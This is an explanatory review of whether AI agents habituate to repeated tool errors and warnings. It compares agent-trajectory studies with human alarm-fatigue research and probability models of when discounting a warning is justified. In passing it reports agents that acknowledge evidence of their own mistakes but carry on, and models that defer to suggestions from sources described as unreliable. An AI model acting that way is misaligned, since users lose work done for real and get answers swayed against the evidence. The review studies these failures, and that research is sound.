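# Do AI Agents Become Habituated to Repeated Errors and Warnings?

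## What habituation is and how it would show in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and reading what they return. Errors are common even when the agent succeeds. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Agents sometimes repeat a call that has just failed, or carry on past a warning that has already appeared many times. People do something similar with alarms that go off too often. One cause is what psychologists call habituation, a decrease in response to a stimulus that results from its repetition rather than from tiredness or sensory loss. It is hard to tell by watching agents whether they habituate to errors and warnings, because at least three other processes can produce the same behaviour.

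### The agent loop

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) shows a short run by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model with about half a billion parameters. The model successfully used a tool to convert 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to write the answer, 54.6806, to a report file. That second call failed, apparently because the model had entered a scrap of code, `str(54.6806)`, where the tool accepted only a plain value. The model repeated exactly the same call in steps three to six and got an error each time, which used up its six-step budget. Gumaan selected the run by a rule, taking the task with the most exact repeats, so it is an extreme case.

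The full record of such a run, with the agent's actions and the tools' replies in order, is its trajectory. A program around the model, the harness, produces it by going round a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness puts together the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request, and sends all of it to the model. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the text, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool. Gumaan writes one turn of the loop as

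$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the context (all the text the model can read at step $t$), $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is what the tool returned, and $\oplus$ means "append".

The equation matters for habituation. An animal that has heard a bell forty times has changed internally, but a language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same throughout a run. In Codex, each request is also stateless, so the harness resends the whole history every time. If the fifth error affects the model differently from the first, the difference must therefore come from the text the model receives, which the harness controls. When the history grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter list of items, which may or may not include a record of earlier errors.

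### The behavioural criteria

Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966, and *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) revised the list and added a tenth. All ten describe behaviour without specifying a mechanism, so *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) can apply them to a single-celled pond organism and a simple electronic circuit. For the same reason, it is at least reasonable to ask whether a language model meets them.

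Smart and colleagues consider only two features necessary for habituation. Let $y_k$ be the size of the response to the $k$-th presentation of a stimulus. First, the response falls over the early presentations and then levels off, never rising from one presentation to the next ($y_{k+1} \le y_k$). Second, the response recovers after a long enough pause in the stimulus, so the next response is larger than the last one before the pause. The other features help to identify habituation, but some habituating systems lack them.

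In dishabituation, the best known of these, a different stimulus brings back the response to the old one. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that has stopped turning towards a bell. If a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn to it. Habituation is also specific to its stimulus, so a new sound should get a response even while the cat ignores the bell. Responses decline less with strong stimuli than with faint ones, and very strong stimuli may produce no detectable decline. Responses decline faster when stimuli come in quick succession than when they are spread out.

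Rankin and colleagues' definition of habituation excludes fatigue and sensory adaptation, and tests for dishabituation and specificity distinguish both from habituation. If a cat stopped turning toward a sound because its neck muscles were tired, it would not turn toward a new sound either, and seeing a mouse pass would not restore its response to the original sound.

The cry-wolf effect, also distinct from habituation, is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. It depends on what followed those warnings, so if a fire breaks out every time the bell rings, the effect should not weaken the response, however often the bell rings.

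### Measuring the response in a trajectory

To carry the criteria over to agents, one needs a stimulus and a response. The stimulus here is a cue: an error message, failed test or warning that should change what the agent does next. The response is that the agent changes course. The size of the response then becomes a rate over many runs:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent changes course after the } k\text{-th cue}}{\text{runs in which the cue appears a } k\text{-th time}}.$$

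$R(k)$ is the agent's response rate at the $k$-th occurrence of an error or warning. Habituation requires $R(k)$ to fall as $k$ rises, so a rate that is low from the start is not habituation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 68 runs whose records held evidence against the agent's mistake before its effects showed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41 no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but went on as before. The agents rarely responded, but without a count by occurrence we can't tell whether they had ever been more responsive. *Failure as a Process* reports that 92% of agents in successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% in failed runs, but it too doesn't separate responses to first signals from responses to later ones.

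In a test of recovery, the pause has to be a series of steps in which the cue does not appear. If the harness only waits an hour and then sends the same text, the model receives the same input as it would have without the wait. Starting a new run with an empty context would restore the response under almost any theory, so it would not help distinguish habituation from other explanations.

The remaining criteria apply more directly to agents. To test dishabituation, a researcher waits until the agent ignores a failing test, inserts an unrelated event such as a lost network connection, and then shows the same failing test again. For specificity, the agent should still respond to a new kind of error at the first-occurrence rate. To test the effect of intensity, the researcher compares an error that halts the program with a one-line warning inside a hundred lines of normal output. $R(k)$ should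 fall faster for the warning.

One difficulty with the measure is deciding what counts as a change of course. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents typically responded with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. A count of changed actions would score that as a success.

The other difficulty is selection, which can make the average response rate fall even if the agent never becomes less responsive. Suppose that in 50 runs the agent has a 90% chance of responding to every cue, in another 50 it has a 10% chance, and the cue disappears once the agent responds. At the first occurrence the average rate is 50%. Nearly all the responsive runs then drop out, and the average falls to 18% at the second occurrence and 11% at the third, because most of the remaining runs had a 10% chance from the start. Comparing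 successive cues within the same run helps a little. A frozen-history test helps more. The researcher stops a run at a chosen point, prepares versions of its history with one, two or five copies of the cue, and asks the model only for the next action, so that every version has the same task and the same difficulty.

### Three rival explanations

The first alternative explanation to habituation is copying, a language model's tendency to repeat text already in its context. The harness records each failed call word for word, so every failure adds another copy of the text the agent should avoid. If this explanation is right, the error message may influence the agent as much as before, but the influence of the recorded calls grows until it outweighs the message's. Gumaan argues for this explanation based on evidence from six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

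An agent may also reasonably infer that the cue is harmless. If a build tool prints the same warning about an outdated library on every run, and every build works, then ignoring the warning saves effort and does no harm. This is a reasonable form of the cry-wolf effect, and it is close to habituation. *Habituation as optimal filtering* treats habituation as inference about whether a stimulus signals a threat. For example, the plant *Mimosa* closes its leaves at a touch but reopens them in continuing rain, since closed leaves interfere with photosynthesis. The two accounts can be distinguished only when a cue keeps recurring and still signals a real problem each time.

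The last rival explanation is that the cue gets lost in a long context. The harness may have removed the message, or the message may still be there but have little influence among so much other text. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports cases of removal. In 38 of 237 inspected runs that paired a DeepSeek Flash model with the Nanobot harness, the model got a compaction notice when it should have first seen a tool's result. In one repair task, compaction kept much of the agent's old reasoning but removed the recent tool results. The agent repeatedly read small stretches of source code and began writing its solution only at the 46th request. To an observer, this looks like indifference to what the tools returned.

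These accounts all predict that a stuck agent may stay stuck, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | The cue repeats | The same cue comes in new words | Several steps pass without the cue | The failed call is gone, but an error notice stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response rate falls towards a floor | Response rises, more so if the new wording is very different | Response partly recovers | Little change, since the cue is still there |
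| Copying of the failed call | Identical repeats rise with each recorded copy of the call | Little change | Little change while the call stays in the context | Identical repeats fall sharply |
| Reasonable inference | Response falls if earlier cues proved harmless, and holds or rises if they proved true | No change if the information is the same | Little change, unless the situation may have altered | Little change if the notice keeps the evidence |
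| Loss in a long context | Response falls with the length of the context, whatever fills it | Little change | No recovery, since the added steps make the context longer | A small rise at most, from the shorter context |

The last column needs the notice because deleting a failed call without one removes both the string the model might copy and the cue that the call failed, so the effect of copying can't be isolated. Gumaan also tried deleting the failed call together with its error message, and the share of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. The model was using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same context produced the same call. Replacing the call with a short notice describing the failure lowered the share to 16%, although with only 24 tasks that drop could be due to chance.

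The table also presents the explanations as mutually exclusive, but in a real run they may combine. For example, an agent could copy a failed call from a context in which compaction has already removed half of the errors.

### Why a retry loop is weak evidence

A retry loop is a run of the same or nearly the same failing action without progress. It is the symptom that people notice, but it does not always mean that the agent is ignoring the error, because a retry can be a response to it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the action they call for. If a server is briefly unavailable, the agent should send the same call again, provided that a second call can do no damage. If an edit fails because a required piece of text is empty, the agent should correct the call. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and inform the user. When the tool's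 reply contained a temporary error and no further guidance, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried too little, repeating the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never repeated it. A measurement of $R(k)$ should leave out errors that a plain retry can fix, because otherwise it would count the correct action as a lapse.

Retries also don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones very well. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the failed tool in about 47% of error events whether or not the run went on to succeed. Many apparent loops are not exact repeats. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which inserted faults into tool-using tasks, 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool. Only 0.8% to 1.8% contained identical repeats, with the same tool and the same arguments.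 The agents were mostly trying variations, which suggests they had not become habituated to the error.

Gumaan's run with the report file consists of identical repeats, but it shows no sign of habituation. The model sent the failed call again right after the first error, so there was no initial response to the error that could decline.

The errors in that run also had consequences, because each one used up one of the six steps and left the file unwritten. Smart and colleagues define habituation as a declining response to an inconsequential stimulus. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) point out in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that the stimulus in the usual experiments normally comes before the behaviour and triggers it, as the bell does with the cat. A tool error instead comes after a call, as its result, and before the next one. Lloyd and colleagues see no reason in principle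 why the ten features should not hold for consequences as well. In their experiments, animals that could switch on a light did so less and less within a session, and fullness does not explain the decline because a light is not food. They expect food and water, which matter more to the animal, to lose their effect far more slowly.

By that reasoning, a warning that lets the work continue is a better place to look for habituation than an error that blocks the task. But an agent that reasons well would also respond less to warnings that never seem to matter. The most useful case is a warning that does not stop the current step but that the agent can check and find true each time, such as a notice that the disk is nearly full. The agent would have no good reason to discount this warning, so if it responded less often with each repetition, and more often again after a pause, the pattern would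 be hard to explain as good judgement.

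## Studies of people who stop responding to alarms and warnings

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied how people respond to repeated alarms. They often find that people respond less over time, but the cause is harder to establish. It may be habituation, the cry-wolf effect, or overload, in which people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they dismiss important warnings along with trivial ones. Overload can make a person miss a warning the first time it appears. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a cue that gets lost in a long context.

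### Laboratory experiments with false alarms

In the experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz studied how false alarms affected the fear and protective behaviour of people waiting under the threat of an electric shock. He tried to separate the two effects by putting people under time pressure. The distinction matters because a person who is no longer frightened may still act. In one version, participants received three successive warnings before the shock was due and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

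An experiment that only repeats false alarms cannot distinguish the cry-wolf effect from habituation, because each false alarm also repeats the warning. Another experiment in the series tried to restore the warnings' credibility by explaining why earlier alarms had been false. This is a better test of the cause because the explanation changes what people have reason to believe without changing how many times they have received the warning. If people then started responding again, they had probably stopped because they had lost trust in the warning, not because they had got used to it. Such a test would still need a control group that heard an irrelevant announcement instead, since any interruption might restore a habituated response.

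In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms while they worked on another task, and varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The remaining 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later reported the same split in a journal article, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

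The students' responses depended on the alarms' reliability, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. Habituation does not easily explain this result, because repetition should lower the response whether the alarms are true or false. However, matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability can be a worse strategy than responding to every alarm. If 75% of alarms are true, a person can't tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then responding to every alarm is correct 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them is correct only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on response rates, so overload seems to have played a smaller part.

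Because a minority of people answer either every alarm or none, average response rates can mislead. A group average of 50% could mean that each person answers half the alarms, or that half the people answer every alarm and the rest answer none.

Later work distinguished two kinds of response to alarms, following the engineer Joachim Meyer. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. On the simplest view, false alarms should reduce only compliance. Missed events should, on this view, reduce only reliance, because people who know that the alarm can miss things will keep checking for themselves.

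*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

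False alarms made students much slower to respond to true ones. They took 1.69 seconds on average with the alarm that gave false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm and 0.37 seconds with the alarm that often missed failures. The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of true alarms but went along with only 35% of false ones, which suggests that they checked the gauge before responding. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while their alarm was silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge then too. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

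This is a cry-wolf effect, but it may not have developed through repetition. Dixon and colleagues told the students beforehand whether the alarm was imperfect and which kind of error it would make, so they had reason to distrust even the first alarm. The published averages combine all the trials, so they don't show whether responses changed over time. A slower response also isn't necessarily worse, since an agent would often be right to take the time to run an extra check before acting on an error message.

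The students with false alarms heard 72 alarms, while the perfect-alarm group heard 40. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the extra interruptions may themselves have disrupted the students' tracking. Such disruption would be closer to overload than to lost trust.

### Security warnings, in the scanner and on the phone

In many early studies of computer security warnings, researchers inferred habituation from a low response. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews several of these studies. In one, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. In another, people responded poorly to every version of a browser warning, and the researchers attributed this to habituation. Neither result shows that the same people had responded better earlier. The agent records in the previous section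 don't show this for agents either.

Repetition seems to reduce what people notice. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues also review, participants went through a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured the decline more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

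A single session can't show whether the response recovers after a pause, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 young adults on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 in four different forms (an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom). They rated how severe each warning was. The researchers also mixed in 20 pictures of ordinary software that were new every day. If the participants were only getting tired, their response to these pictures should have fallen too.

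Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as a warning was repeated within a day, and activity in the insula, a region deeper in the brain, fell from day to day. Participants averaged 9.1 fixations (points where the eye came to rest) per viewing on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Brain activity and fixations partly recovered overnight, although the recovery in brain activity was not significant on the fifth day. The response to polymorphic warnings fell more slowly but did not recover any better.

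This is the clearest evidence of habituation among the human studies here. The response fell with repetition and recovered after a pause, and the comparison with new pictures makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. Because the participants were only looking at pictures of warnings, they had little to learn about whether the warnings were reliable, but they also didn't have to obey them. A person may look at a familiar warning more briefly because they already know what it says, and still do the right thing.

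Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured what people did. Each weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record sound at any time or sell browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 permission screens a day.

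At the start, the students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose screen always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose screen kept changing refused 76%. In the statistical model, each additional unchanging screen multiplied the odds of refusal by $e^{-0.027}$, or about 0.97. Over the roughly 71 screens each student saw, this reduces the odds to about 15% of their original value.

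The cry-wolf effect could explain some of this decline. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app. The students may therefore have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. About 63% of the screens also listed only harmless permissions, so accepting without reading was usually correct. Vance and colleagues reply that neither group faced any danger, yet the students with changing screens stayed more careful. This is good evidence that part of the decline depended on the warning's appearance, but it doesn't show that all of it did. Refusals also fell by 11 points among students with changing screens, and people might treat a redesigned warning as a new one that has not yet proved false.

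The evidence for recovery is also weaker here than in the scanner. After at least a day without warnings, the odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high. Vance and colleagues report this increase as significant at the 5% level, but they appear to have used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.06.

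People may also repeat their own earlier responses. The same review describes a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues in which participants remembered how they had responded to previous warnings and did the same with new ones, even if the risk had changed. Sunshine and colleagues attributed this to habituation, but it looks at least as much like the copying that Gumaan proposes for AI agents.

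### Alerts in clinics and control centres

Laboratory studies can control what people see, but the participants have little at stake. "Alert fatigue" is a common explanation for why clinicians dismiss so many alerts in electronic health records. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) splits this idea into two hypotheses. One is that clinicians are overloaded, so they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. The other is that they become desensitised, which in this study means much the same as habituated, so they should respond best to a new alert in its first months and less well afterwards.

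The data cover 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or overdue tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The number of patients and visits had no detectable effect on whether clinicians accepted reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues interpret both declines as evidence of overload.

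The result for repeated reminders is hard to attribute to one cause. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as a burden because they probably contain little new information, but habituation also predicts a weaker response to them. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test also has a good reason to dismiss the reminder when it reappears. Low acceptance may even cause the repeats. If accepting a reminder often resolves it, clinicians who accept fewer reminders will see more of them again.

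When clinicians dismissed the first instance of a reminder for a patient, they dismissed 87.9% of the later instances for that patient. When they accepted the first, they dismissed 51.9% of the later ones. This gap isn't strong evidence of a decline, because stable differences would also produce it. Some clinicians dismiss most reminders, and some reminders don't suit the patient. The same selection problem affects averages over agent runs.

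Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking 46 clinicians' responses to six new reminders month by month. Responses peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Responses to two others rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the data did not support desensitisation.

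That conclusion seems right for a slow decline over months, but the test could have missed a fast one. In the scanner, the response to a warning dropped at the second exposure, and a monthly average can hide a change that happens within a few days. The clinicians were also already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had become habituated to reminders in general, they would have responded weakly to a new one from the start. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find a gradual decline, in which doctors' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

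Medical reviews and interviews from 2026 have not settled why people stop responding to alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, defines alert fatigue as both high dismissal rates and a shift from careful to automatic thinking. This may be useful for describing the problem, but the definition already includes one possible explanation for the dismissals. The review cites a study of British hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift dismissed more of them than those who received fewer than 10. It notes that the study covered a single point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it can't establish the cause.

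The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covered 48 studies that looked at alerts. The effects were mostly negative in 30 of them, and several linked frequent false alerts to staff ignoring alarms. False alerts add to workload and lower trust, so this pattern fits both overload and the cry-wolf effect.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they dismissed some alerts because they appeared as soon as staff opened a patient's chart to do something else, and others because they were irrelevant to their role. Staff could dismiss such an alert the first time they saw it, before any repetition or false alarms. Some participants said they felt less fatigue from alerts that were never useful, because they did not rely on them at all.

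Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts, but researchers did not find that this made them less responsive to true ones. A conflict alert tells a controller that two aircraft may be about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used flight tracks to determine which of 495 conflict alerts were true. It classed 45% as false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%. The study found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts were slower to respond to true ones or more likely to ignore them, either of which would have suggested that they had learned to distrust the system. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), compared five facilities and found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

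Centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true ones. A study that counted only responses would have reported a cry-wolf effect, even though ignoring a false alert is not a failure.

Controllers could also see the aircraft for themselves and often changed a flight path before the alert came, so their good performance doesn't show that they trusted the alerts. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less. We also can't learn from the study what happens when nearly every alert is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace and judged 313 false.

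Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were nuisances, but they based this partly on whether and when controllers responded. Data like these can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect, because if controllers began to ignore true alerts, the estimate would count some of those alerts as nuisances.

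### Public weather warnings

Tornado warnings are rarer than clinical alerts, and ignoring a true one can be fatal. Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make the public complacent, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, which counts against the cry-wolf effect. The number of warnings did not predict it either, which counts against habituation.

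One reason may be that people did not know how often the warnings were false. They thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates of the false alarm rate did not correlate with the real rate in their county. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, although a survey can't show that the belief caused the behaviour.

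Another study, by Trainor and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. According to *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026), it found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had experienced, but did predict how they responded. If false alarms caused the difference in responses, people must have adjusted to the rate without being able to report it. But counties also differ in many other ways, such as how often real tornadoes strike, which could explain the difference instead.

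Many researchers still consider the risk serious. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of the cry-wolf effect, told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research hints people become more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms. The surveys don't refute this, but they show that frequent false alarms don't always measurably reduce people's response.

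### Designs that can separate the causes

Most of these studies can't separate habituation from the cry-wolf effect. In the app store, for example, students who had seen more warnings had also had more chances to learn that nothing bad happened. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to vary the number of warnings and their accuracy independently. One group might receive five warnings and another forty. Within each group, all of the warnings would be true for half the people, and only a quarter would be true for the other half. Only habituation predicts a weaker response after forty true warnings than after five. To test for overload, the researcher would keep the warnings the same and make the rest of the task harder.

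Such an experiment is difficult to run with people, because someone who has already heard warnings can't be returned to their earlier state and given different ones. It is easier with an AI agent, because a frozen-history test can give the same model histories with different numbers of true and false warnings. The histories should be equally long and contain the same earlier actions by the agent, so that differences in its responses can't be explained by the model losing track of information in a long context or copying its earlier actions.

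The human studies also suggest how to score an agent's responses. A researcher should count responses to true and false warnings separately, because combining them would have made the air traffic data look like a cry-wolf effect. The researcher should also track responses one warning at a time, because the largest drop may come between the first and the second, and record whether the agent checks each warning as well as whether it changes course.

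## When discounting a repeated signal is the right inference

An agent can have good reason to respond less to a cue that keeps proving harmless, such as the build tool's warning about an outdated library. Anyone who claims that an agent has become habituated therefore has to show that it responded less than the evidence justified. Basic probability theory provides a baseline for that comparison.

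### Warnings that have always been harmless

Suppose an agent meets a new warning and has no idea how often it signals a real fault. A uniform prior represents this ignorance by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the warning has appeared $n$ times and signalled a real fault $k$ times, the chance that the next one is real is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to describe an ideal observer of coin tosses. When every past warning has been harmless, $k = 0$ and the estimate is $1/(n+2)$. It is one half before the first warning, one third after one harmless warning and one twelfth after ten.

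Whether the agent should check also depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a check. Suppose a check carries a loss of 1 and a missed fault a loss of 20. Ignoring the warning then has an expected loss of $20p$, so checking is better as long as $p$ is above 0.05. The estimate of $p$ falls to exactly 0.05 after 18 harmless occurrences, so ignoring the warning is justified only after more than 18. An agent that stopped checking after the third would be stopping too soon, although it would be right to give the warning less weight.

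The cutoff depends heavily on the assumptions. If the loss from a missed fault is 1,000, the agent needs more than 998 harmless occurrences. If one of the earlier warnings was real, it needs more than 38. But if the agent starts out believing that only one warning in ten is real, and its estimate falls as $1/(n+10)$, more than 10 are enough. A language model has probably read many harmless build warnings in training, so even a weak response to the first warning could be reasonable.

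The calculation also assumes that the agent finds out each time whether the warning was harmless. If it can find out only by checking, it stops learning when it stops checking. Each check then has a little value beyond the fault it might catch, so an agent that expects many more warnings should keep checking somewhat longer.

Security teams face an extreme version of this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. If the alerts all looked alike, checking every one would be worthwhile only if the harm from a missed attack outweighed the effort of 10,000 checks. Below that threshold, discounting the alerts is reasonable, but it would still mean missing between two and thirteen attacks a day.

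### Calls that keep failing

Repetition should have the opposite effect when the thing that recurs is a real failure. Suppose a call fails, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the error is transient, such as a brief server outage, or permanent, such as a wrong argument. A retry of a transient error succeeds half the time, and a retry of a permanent one never does. If the first retry fails, the chance that the error is transient becomes

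$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

After $m$ failed retries it is $1/(1+2^m)$, and the next retry has half that chance of working.

| Failed retries | Chance that the error is transient | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Now suppose a retry takes one step, while diagnosing and fixing the error takes five steps and always works. A retry is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in five, so the agent should retry once and then diagnose the error.

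Real retries are less informative than this if they come in quick succession. Ten immediate retries can all fail because of the same one-minute outage, so an agent learns more by waiting before it tries again. The wording of the error can matter more than the number of failures. If the message reports an invalid argument, the agent should treat the chance of a transient error as near zero from the first failure.

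A good reasoner's response rate $R(k)$ should therefore fall when harmless warnings recur and rise when real failures recur. Sensible discounting might explain why an agent ignores its twentieth notice about an outdated library, but it can't explain why an agent sends a malformed call for the fifth time.

### Observations that separate inference from habituation

Recovery after a pause and dishabituation are less help here than they are in ruling out fatigue, because a good reasoner can show both. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes an organism that estimates the strength of a stimulus from noisy signals. Its response is the probability that the true strength is above a danger threshold $\psi$:

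$$y_t = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{x}_t - \psi}{\sigma_t}\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated strength, $\sigma_t$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns its argument into a probability. A weak stimulus stays below the threshold. Each repetition makes the organism more certain of this, so $\sigma_t$ shrinks and the response falls. The model also assumes that the strength can drift, so uncertainty grows again during a pause and the response recovers. In simulations it reproduced stimulus specificity and dishabituation too. An agent could pass all of these tests for habituation while reasoning well about a world that changes.

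This model uses only the strength of the signals as evidence, but an agent can often read what followed each warning. A better test would therefore give the agent two frozen histories, each with 20 earlier warnings. If all 20 were harmless, the estimated probability that the next warning is real is $1/22$, or about 0.05, which is just low enough to justify ignoring it under the costs above. If all 20 were real, the estimate is $21/22$, or about 0.95. A rational agent should respond very differently in the two histories, whereas repetition alone should lower the response by about the same amount in both.

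Another test is to change the stakes. After 20 harmless warnings, an agent should start checking again if it is told in its instructions that a missed fault now carries a penalty of 1,000 instead of 20. As a control, some runs should get an irrelevant instruction of the same length. It also helps to ask the model separately how often the warnings have been right. If it gives the correct rate but then ignores it, it has kept track of the evidence but isn't using it well.

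### Reliability that a model is told about

Researchers have tested whether language models adjust their trust to a source's reliability, mostly with advice, search results and teammates, and rarely with warnings. The simplest experiments state the reliability in the prompt. Suppose a source answers a four-option question correctly with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its suggestion should change the log-odds of the suggested answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by $\log(3r/(1-r))$. This change is zero when $r$ is 25%, the rate of chance, and negative below that.

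*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) tested two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, against this standard. Both became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25% or at zero. They moved away from an answer when the hint described it as wrong, but they failed to derive that kind of negative information from a low accuracy figure.

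Other models respond more to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions from sources described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Gemma followed 1.3% of the suggestions when the source was described as 20% reliable and 58.6% when it was described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's changed little. How far a model should defer also depends on how sure it is of its own answer, so a steeper rise is not necessarily better.

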